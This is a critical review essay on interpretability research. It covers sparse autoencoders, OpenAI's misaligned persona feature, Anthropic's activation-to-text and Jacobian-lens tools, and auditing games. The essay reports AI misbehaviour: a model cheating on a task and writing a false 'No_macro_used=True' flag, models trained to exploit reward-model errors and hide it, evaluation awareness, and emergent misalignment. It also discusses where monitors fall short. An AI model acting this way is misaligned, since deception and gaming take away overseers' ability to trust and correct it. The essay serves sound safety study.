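OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) began by saying that nobody yet understood the activity inside language models. OpenAI explained that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its parts, but a neural network cannot be divided into identifiable parts like a car. It called its 16 million features "oft-interpretable" and illustrated them with passages of text on which they were active. One responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The announcement described no steering tests and did not claim that the features explained GPT-4's behaviour, so it claimed understanding only in the weakest sense, that researchers had located a concept.

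OpenAI also acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern, that others were sometimes active on text unrelated to their supposed concept, and that there were no good ways to check whether an interpretation was valid. It disclosed how much worse GPT-4 performed when it ran on the SAE's reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the announcement, explains that an SAE has to be very large to recover all the relevant features because a language model learns so many concepts. OpenAI thought that a full map might take billions or trillions of features. Anthropic's researchers had estimated that finding every feature with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

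OpenAI hoped that features would soon be useful for monitoring and steering models, and that interpretability could "one day" give strong assurances about how powerful models behave. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* that the results "can help humans better understand the safety and robustness of AI models". This was a claim about what one set of results could already do, whereas OpenAI had described what a whole field might eventually achieve.

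### Is there one correct list of features?

Anthropic's announcement compared features to the words in a dictionary and described every internal state of the model as a combination of features. This suggests that the model has a fixed vocabulary, and that a good enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) will recover it. A safety team that wants to monitor "the deception feature" makes the same assumption.

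The 2024 paper already contained evidence that its features gave an incomplete picture of the model. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. A concept was much more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion working features. The model may still represent such a concept by combining other features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but no single feature will be labelled with that concept. This is a problem for safety work because the most dangerous knowledge, such as the details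 of an obscure toxin, may also be rare in the training text.

Templeton and colleagues also warned that some results might change if an SAE grouped concepts related to dishonesty differently, though they said they had seen no evidence of this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) then showed on smaller models that how an SAE groups concepts depends on its size.

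The researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and added features from the larger SAEs to the smaller ones. If adding a feature makes the smaller SAE's reconstruction more accurate, the feature carries information that SAE had missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the SAE is counting the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they predicted the outcome from the angle between two features' directions, which worked fairly well. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by half as much.

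Larger SAEs can capture features that small ones miss, but they have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues explain with coloured shapes. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE has room for all nine combinations. Because training rewards using few features at a time, the larger SAE tends to learn a single "blue square" feature and has no separate feature for blue.

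To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. It split each direction into about four parts on average. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that features are indivisible units.

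The study covered two fairly small language models and no SAE as large as Anthropic's. Leask and colleagues think SAEs may still be useful and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. But the result means that a safety claim such as "we switched off the deception feature" is incomplete unless it specifies which SAE the feature came from. A larger SAE might have split the same concept into several narrower features, or combined it with something else.

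### Do good labels show that a model has learned something?

A second assumption was that if a labeller can describe features accurately, the features must reflect what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models, and made copies that had learned nothing by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. Then they trained SAEs on the activations of both the original models and the randomized copies.

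The researchers picked 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. It was then given new passages with certain words marked, and had to predict whether the feature was active on those words. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped. A control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure. The trained version still did better among the smallest models, which is worrying because safety claims are usually about large models.

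A scrambled network's features are easy to describe even though the network can't write a sentence, probably because many of them respond to one particular word. Such a feature gets an accurate label, but its activity shows only that the word was in the text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract concepts, but it did not increase in later layers of scrambled models.

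This weakens one part of the 2024 evidence. Anthropic's comparison with random neurons showed that features are easier to describe than neurons. To show that the scores reflected learning, Anthropic would also have needed a comparison with a scrambled copy of Claude. Other parts are hardly affected. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Greek, in Japanese and in a photograph is detecting more than a word. So is a feature that responds to coding errors in several programming languages but ignores the same misspelling in ordinary English.

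### Are features better than simpler tools?

Even if the list of features is somewhat arbitrary and the scores are too generous, SAEs might still be the best way to detect what matters. Templeton and colleagues had some evidence for this. For several concepts, they built simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find a feature. The simple directions were harder to interpret than the features and usually worse for steering, but they said it remained to be seen whether the features had a real advantage in practice.

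In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for that advantage in detection. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from the front page or whether one sentence followed from another. For each task, they trained probes on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the activations directly, with five standard methods, and others used the 16 or 128 SAE features that best separated the two classes. They repeated the main tests on a Llama model from Meta.

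A researcher who tries enough methods will always find some task on which their favourite wins. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on one set of data and then measured it on another. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it made the average result slightly worse. Including it brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, even with as few as two, or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, they compared the SAE probe directly with a standard probe and again found no benefit.

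The tests on unfamiliar data are the most relevant to the hope for a "test set for safety". On eight tasks, the researchers changed the data after training, for example by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The SAE had a feature that an automated labeller had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, but the SAE probe still did poorly on translated sentences. Reducing the probe from eight features to the most relevant one raised its score by only 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

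None of the study's 113 tasks involved a model that was hiding something, and the study tested detection, so it doesn't undermine Anthropic's steering results. An SAE also doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. In the forgetting experiment, it and not a conventional probe could reveal a feature for inner conflict that nobody had thought to look for. But for detecting something that researchers can already name and have examples of, the evidence favours the simpler probe.

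These criticisms came largely from people who had worked on SAEs. Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Leask and the Kantamneni studies, and his team at Google DeepMind published its own negative results in 2025 before turning to the pragmatic approach.

### What is left of the 2024 claims

The central technical claim has held up. SAEs can find recognisable patterns in a large commercial model, including some abstract ones. The claim that changing these patterns changes what the model writes has also held up, since none of the later tests contradicted it. But it still covers only particular features, pushed to extreme levels, on a small number of prompts.

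An SAE can still be called a map, but it is only one of several possible maps of a single layer, and its size affects both what it leaves out and where it draws the boundaries. In 2024 there was no direct evidence that these techniques could serve as a test set for safety. In the simplest version of that claim, researchers train a detector on labelled features and trust it in new situations, and the poor results on unfamiliar data count against this. Ten months after publishing the features, Anthropic still wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

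If the May 2024 announcement had claimed only what its evidence supported, it would have read: "We found millions of candidate features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Those we examined closely usually matched their labels when strongly active, and forcing some of them to extreme values changed the model's answers as we expected. We have not yet shown that we can use this to make a model safer or to tell whether it is safe."

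## Do newer tools for reading a model's internal states support stronger conclusions?

The features of 2024 had two weaknesses as evidence about safety. Their labels came from the texts that activated them most, and most of the experiments pushed them far beyond their normal levels. Four announcements between June 2025 and October 2026 described attempts to do better. OpenAI connected a feature to a specific kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic trained copies of Claude to describe activations in sentences, and later published a tool that picks out the words a model is close to using. Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, argued that researchers could have read most ordinary neurons all along. Some of these experiments explain particular answers better than the 2024 work did, but each announcement, or the reaction to it, includes a safety claim that the experiments can't support alone.

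### OpenAI's villain feature

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, can change a model in ways its developers don't expect. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code also starts to behave badly on unrelated topics, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) investigates why. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly. The fine-tuned model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work and selling valuables.

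The researchers trained an SAE on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they expected the relevant features to have formed before it became a chatbot. They then looked for features that changed during fine-tuning and found one whose activity rose notably more after fine-tuning on wrong answers than on correct ones. To name it, they searched a large amount of internet text for the passages that activated it most. These included German airmen joking about firing on a crowd, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man boasting that no woman could resist him. The researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

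When OpenAI added the feature's direction to the original model's activations, the model gave misaligned answers, and adding more of it produced more of them. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the bad behaviour. It removed nearly all of it in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but a good deal remained in the one fine-tuned on bad legal information. OpenAI also notes that adding enough of the direction to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent.

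This is stronger evidence than the steering tests of 2024 because the researchers learned something about what the feature does without steering, as well as what it can do when steered. Training alone made the feature more active in the models that misbehaved, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour that no one had produced by steering. But the legal model shows that the feature isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that had become less active during fine-tuning and found that turning some of these back up also made misaligned models behave better. The announcement's subtitle, which says that a persona feature "controls" emergent misalignment, therefore overstates that feature's role.

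The announcement's strongest safety claim is that emergent misalignment "can be detected and mitigated". The evidence for mitigation comes from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. The score covers only the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions, and is the share of those answers that a second language model judges to be misaligned.

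The researchers report that they can use persona features to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases the features predicted misalignment before the sampled answers revealed any. OpenAI suggests that the methods could lead to a general-purpose "early warning system" for use during training. This would require the features to respond to kinds of misalignment other than the one used to find them. The misaligned models in these experiments were easy to recognise because they acted like villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the research, describes their answers as "stereotypically malicious". A model that had learned to flatter its users, or to hide a failed test from a programmer, might have nothing in common with a villain of this kind.

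OpenAI hedged the suggestion properly and called its methods preliminary. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, omits the hedge. It credits the researchers with methods to "detect, control, and reverse these behaviors", and with preventing potential future harm. The researchers had found one feature that becomes more active when GPT-4o learns wrong answers in a narrow field, and that affects how often the model then gives villainous answers elsewhere. This feature is a good candidate for a warning sign of this particular problem.

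### Turning activations into sentences

Someone still has to work out what a feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a method that skips this step by producing ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" V receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs about it. The "reconstructor" R receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to make this error as small as possible:

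average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first taught the verbalizer to summarize the text the model had just read, because untrained copies wrote nonsense. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

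The formula doesn't reward explanations for being true, so the two copies could score well using a private code in which, say, a mention of bananas stood for French. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

But an explanation can help the reconstructor and still be partly false. One explanation of a couplet about a hungry rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the text mentioned no jacket. The researchers had a smaller Claude model check many such claims against the text the model had been reading. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved. The explanations were more reliable about broad themes than about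 details. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

These checks work only for claims about the text. The important claims for safety are about what the model is planning or has noticed, and those can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether editing an explanation changes what the model does. In the explanation for the rabbit couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time.

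Another edit gives better evidence. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. In the rabbit couplet, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", which might have made the model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. This edit didn't add the new answer to the explanation, so the explanation had probably captured something the model was using to choose.

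The most convincing case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the one word in the prompt, "vodka", that might have suggested it. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The explanations led the researchers to guess that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the guess.

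The announcement makes a stronger claim about a case in which another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to Anthropic, the method "revealed" that Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection. This follows only if the activation contained that motive and the verbalizer reported it. If the activation contained only the macro and the false statement, the verbalizer, which is a copy of a language model, could have inferred the motive, since almost anyone who saw the script would suspect a trick. The research paper says, in a passage that yogesh quotes, that the verbalizer "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes".

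yogesh concludes that the method may fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool. This is too harsh, because an unreliable source can still be useful to people who check what it tells them, as the Russian case shows. But "suggested" would have been a better verb than "revealed". Anthropic uses it in the same list, for the finding that its models recognised tests more often than they said.

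The explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. The researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation mentioned a test. An automated grader classified the explanations, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 97% of the 186 they checked by hand. This shows that the grader classifies explanations correctly, but not whether the explanations are true.

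The measure is also sensitive to small errors, because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If each explanation had an independent 0.35% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 16% of transcripts would count through mistakes alone. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than this, at least in those conversations. But test scenarios are stranger, and the strangeness alone might lead a verbalizer to mention a test. To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations flagged for harmful content, where measured awareness was also low, and found that making a test more realistic reduced measured awareness. Their results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents "this is a test" more often in tests than in real use. The 16% estimate is much less certain, because researchers can observe what the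 model represents only through methods like this one.

The tool also misses a lot. Researchers who had planted a motive in a model found it 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation, which limits its use as a monitor. It produces readable hypotheses about activations, which are usually better on themes than on details. Anthropic itself tries to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them.

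### From eight legs to six

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues. Anthropic's announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), begins by explaining that people don't notice most of what their brains do, but can describe, control and reason with a small part of it. In neuroscience, the global workspace is the proposed system that makes this part available to the rest of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that works similarly.

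Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output changes when somebody slightly changes each input. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures the effect of an activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Roughly, the score of a word w for an activation h is

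score(w) ≈ (average of ∂y/∂h) · h

where y is the model's tendency to produce w later on. A probe finds information that may have no effect on the output, but a word scores highly here only if activations like this one tend to lead to it. The average can still mislead in an unusual context, and derivatives describe small changes better than large ones.

Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment newsletters, retold the best-known experiment. The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered "eight". The word "spider" was in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens detected it in Claude's internal states. When the researchers replaced the internal "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "six". In another test, they asked Claude to copy a sentence while working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the copied sentence, but the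 lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

The spider experiment improves on switching features off, which Anthropic did in 2024 with its question about Kobe Bryant's state capital. Disabling part of a network can spoil an answer in many ways, most of which reveal little about how the model reached it. In the spider experiment, the researchers' explanation predicted a specific new answer, and the model gave it. This is good evidence that Claude used "spider" as a step towards "eight". If the same swap also produced the ant's answer to other questions, such as whether the animal has antennae, that would be good evidence of a general mechanism. Otherwise, swapping in "ant" might simply make "six" more likely.

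Banyan Hill presented the research as a sign that the black box was starting to open, and wrote that researchers now understood what they saw well enough to "test it, change it and eventually make it more reliable". The spider experiment supports the claims about testing and changing, in that example. To make a model more reliable this way, researchers would need the reasoning behind its harmful behaviour to pass through the workspace, where the lens can detect it. This may not happen, because on the theory itself, as Bownds summarises it, most of a model's processing stays automatic and inaccessible. A habit of writing insecure code could be automatic in the same way as a typist's habits.

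The newsletter also gives an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Claude ignored the instructions hidden in fake search results, while the lens showed the words "fake", "fraud" and "secret". Banyan Hill suggests that researchers might eventually detect and stop such attacks as they happen. But Claude resisted this attack, and the attacks that matter most are those that succeed. Some may succeed because nothing like "fake" becomes active. Researchers would have to test the lens on successful attacks before relying on it to detect attacks.

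Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a contribution from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the brain theory behind the paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve a paper, but it isn't a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* came a little closer to replication by reproducing a small example on an open model. It also concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Banyan Hill told its readers that Anthropic wasn't claiming consciousness.

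The evidence would support this version of the newsletter's claim: "Researchers can pick out some of the concepts Claude uses on the way to an answer, and can sometimes swap one for another and predict how the answer will change."

### Were the neurons readable all along?

All three of these methods add a new device for translating a model's activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need one. Researchers had turned to patterns spread across many neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron could have several meanings for other reasons. Cammarata proposes one,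 which he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one concept to related ones as it develops. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He helped write the 2020 paper that made it a textbook case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Because people can find something in common between almost any two objects, a label deserves more trust if it also predicts what the neuron doesn't respond to.

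Cammarata then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. With modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, he makes a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised a technical companion paper.

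The sample of 500 is large enough that chance alone would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The comparison with 1.7% is weaker, and the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new figures do not measure the same thing. The earlier project, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Leike, Wu and colleagues, had GPT-4 write explanations and then scored them. A neuron with one main meaning and a jumble of weaker responses could score badly on that test and still count towards the 70%. Finding out how much of the increase is real would require applying both tests to the same neurons.

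The number of meanings also depends on how a researcher defines a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to split a neuron's activity into separate clusters of meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found about five clusters per neuron. Cammarata might call the same five clusters one concept with four offshoots. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and says that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the Qwen figures depend on the choice of certain thresholds. The essay, revised on 30 October, now says that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

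Even a correct label for a neuron may only describe a correlation. Leike and colleagues admitted that, for this reason, their explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers replace the neuron's activity with its activity on another input and check whether the model's answer changes as the label predicts.

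Nanda's more basic objection is that a list of what each neuron means doesn't show what the neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which sounds harmless but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and most behaviour probably involves far more than two neurons at a time.

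The gaps in the list add to this problem. If the sample is representative, about 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 92,000, have no single main meaning. Suppose that some behaviour depends on ten neurons, and that each label is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. With the 90% estimated for Qwen, it would be 35%. These figures are only illustrative, since having one main meaning is not the same as having a correct label, and mistakes may not be independent. Cammarata would object to the assumption of independence in particular. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer limits what its neighbours can be, so that mistakes become easier to spot as the grid fills up. This is a reasonable hope, though people who do crosswords also know how long a wrong answer can survive if it fits the letters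 around it.

The essay is more cautious than its title. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and labels as "highly speculative" his suggestion that studying a network's own neurons and connections might be most of what researchers need. Some readers went further. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "we can start making alignment into a 'normal science'". That would follow only if the labels passed causal tests, researchers could explain how neurons work together, and those explanations predicted what a model does in untested situations. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* argues that solving interpretability would solve many of the hardest problems of AI safety or bring them much closer to a solution, but warns that Cammarata may well be wrong.

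Press coverage was also divided, sometimes within one article. The headline of Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* says that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem, but the text says he offers no definitive proof. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) was clearer, saying that more legible systems would not mean that anyone could find or prevent every dangerous behaviour.

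Cammarata's view of deception supports that caution. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a useful first frame, but expects the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that researchers won't know until they look. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to find one such concept among unexplained neurons. If he is right, developers will have to understand much more of a model before they can judge from its internals whether it deceives people.

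## What does one successful audit show about other models?

Researchers can't yet read a whole network, but they can test whether investigators with existing tools can find a flaw deliberately hidden in a model. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, and three of its four teams found the flaw. How far that result applies to other models depends on how closely a planted flaw resembles the flaws in models that companies release.

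### Planting a hidden goal

Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second AI system trained to imitate human ratings. A chatbot can learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which announced a paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes how researchers deliberately produced this fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

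The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on machine-written documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five as a check, and the model also exploited errors outside the 47. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general aim of scoring well rather than a collection of separate habits.

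At this stage the model's answers openly described high scores as its goal, so the researchers also trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour.

### What the four teams found

The four teams did not know how the model had acquired its quirks. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies through an API. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason.

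The model did many odd things in ordinary conversation, such as including chocolate in a sushi recipe. When auditors asked it to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as private planning notes, and the model sometimes continued the notes by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the full list, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fourth team had no data to search and failed. Anthropic concluded that access to the data had been crucial. That is probably right, given how the other teams succeeded, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because the fourth team also lacked the model's weights and so couldn't use an SAE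 or any other white-box tool.

The fastest team did use an SAE. One researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features they activated, and found the crucial documents within 90 minutes. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. He counts the experiment among his favourite successes in interpretability.

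Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Then they tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Searching the training data with the same sentence found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the SAE may only have matched them by topic.

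The SAE had a clearer advantage in explaining a single answer. If an auditor searches the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, they find other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe represent reward-model errors, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is understanding in the third of the five senses, explaining a behaviour. Anthropic still wrote that its work so far "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

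### From one model to "all the cases"

Anthropic's announcement reports that three of the four teams answered correctly. It calls this "only one experiment" and advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "Multiple blue teams succeeded" and that some of them had used interpretability tools productively. Both statements are true, but he offered the experiment as an example of interpretability at work without mentioning the team that failed, the role of the training data, or the search that had worked as well as the SAE.

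Amodei's next paragraph describes the hope of a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of faults in a model. He calls this a long-run aspiration and says the methods still have to scale, so he doesn't claim that the experiment achieved it. But a reader who knew only his account would still think that interpretability contributed more to the experiment's result than it did.

Marks's team had tested one case, but he made a much broader claim to VentureBeat. He said of hidden objectives that "we could probably catch it in all the cases where this happens", though perhaps not in future. His colleague Evan Hubinger told the same reporter that finding models' hidden goals was still very much an open problem.

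The audited model differed from a released one in ways that helped the teams. Researchers had planted the flaw, so it had a single cause that they could write down and check answers against. The teams knew that something was wrong, and later had an example of it. People who audit a new model may be looking for something that isn't there, and have to decide when to stop. Most importantly, three teams received data containing the documents that taught the model about the errors. If a model gradually learned to please its graders over millions of ordinary examples, its training data might contain no such documents, and Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect to find them in practice.

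The model's secrecy training also had a gap, because it covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. When researchers made the model write the user's side too, it sometimes wrote questions about what it had been trained to hide.

The game also included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not show how often the teams would have wrongly reported one. The evidence supports only the claim that three of four teams, who knew that a model had a fault and had seen an example of it, identified the cause with the help of training data that described it.

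### Testing the auditors on more models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can start fresh each time. Under realistic conditions, an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reported only the higher figure in its summary on social media.

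Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and discovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on the post at LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that the agents had missed deliberate underperformance in research and faked programming tests, which the commenter considered among the most dangerous of the ten behaviours.

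For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then used copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to build 56 models for auditors to practise on. They planted 14 behaviours in the models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned a behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used either milder or stronger training to stop the models confessing. They report that the models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51% of the test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger version.

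An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table gives the reported success rates for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
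| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful methods looks inside the model. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with particular behaviours. On one group of models, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, but several other tools did better. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions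 about puzzles.

Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. A tool like this can make an auditor more confident but less accurate.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

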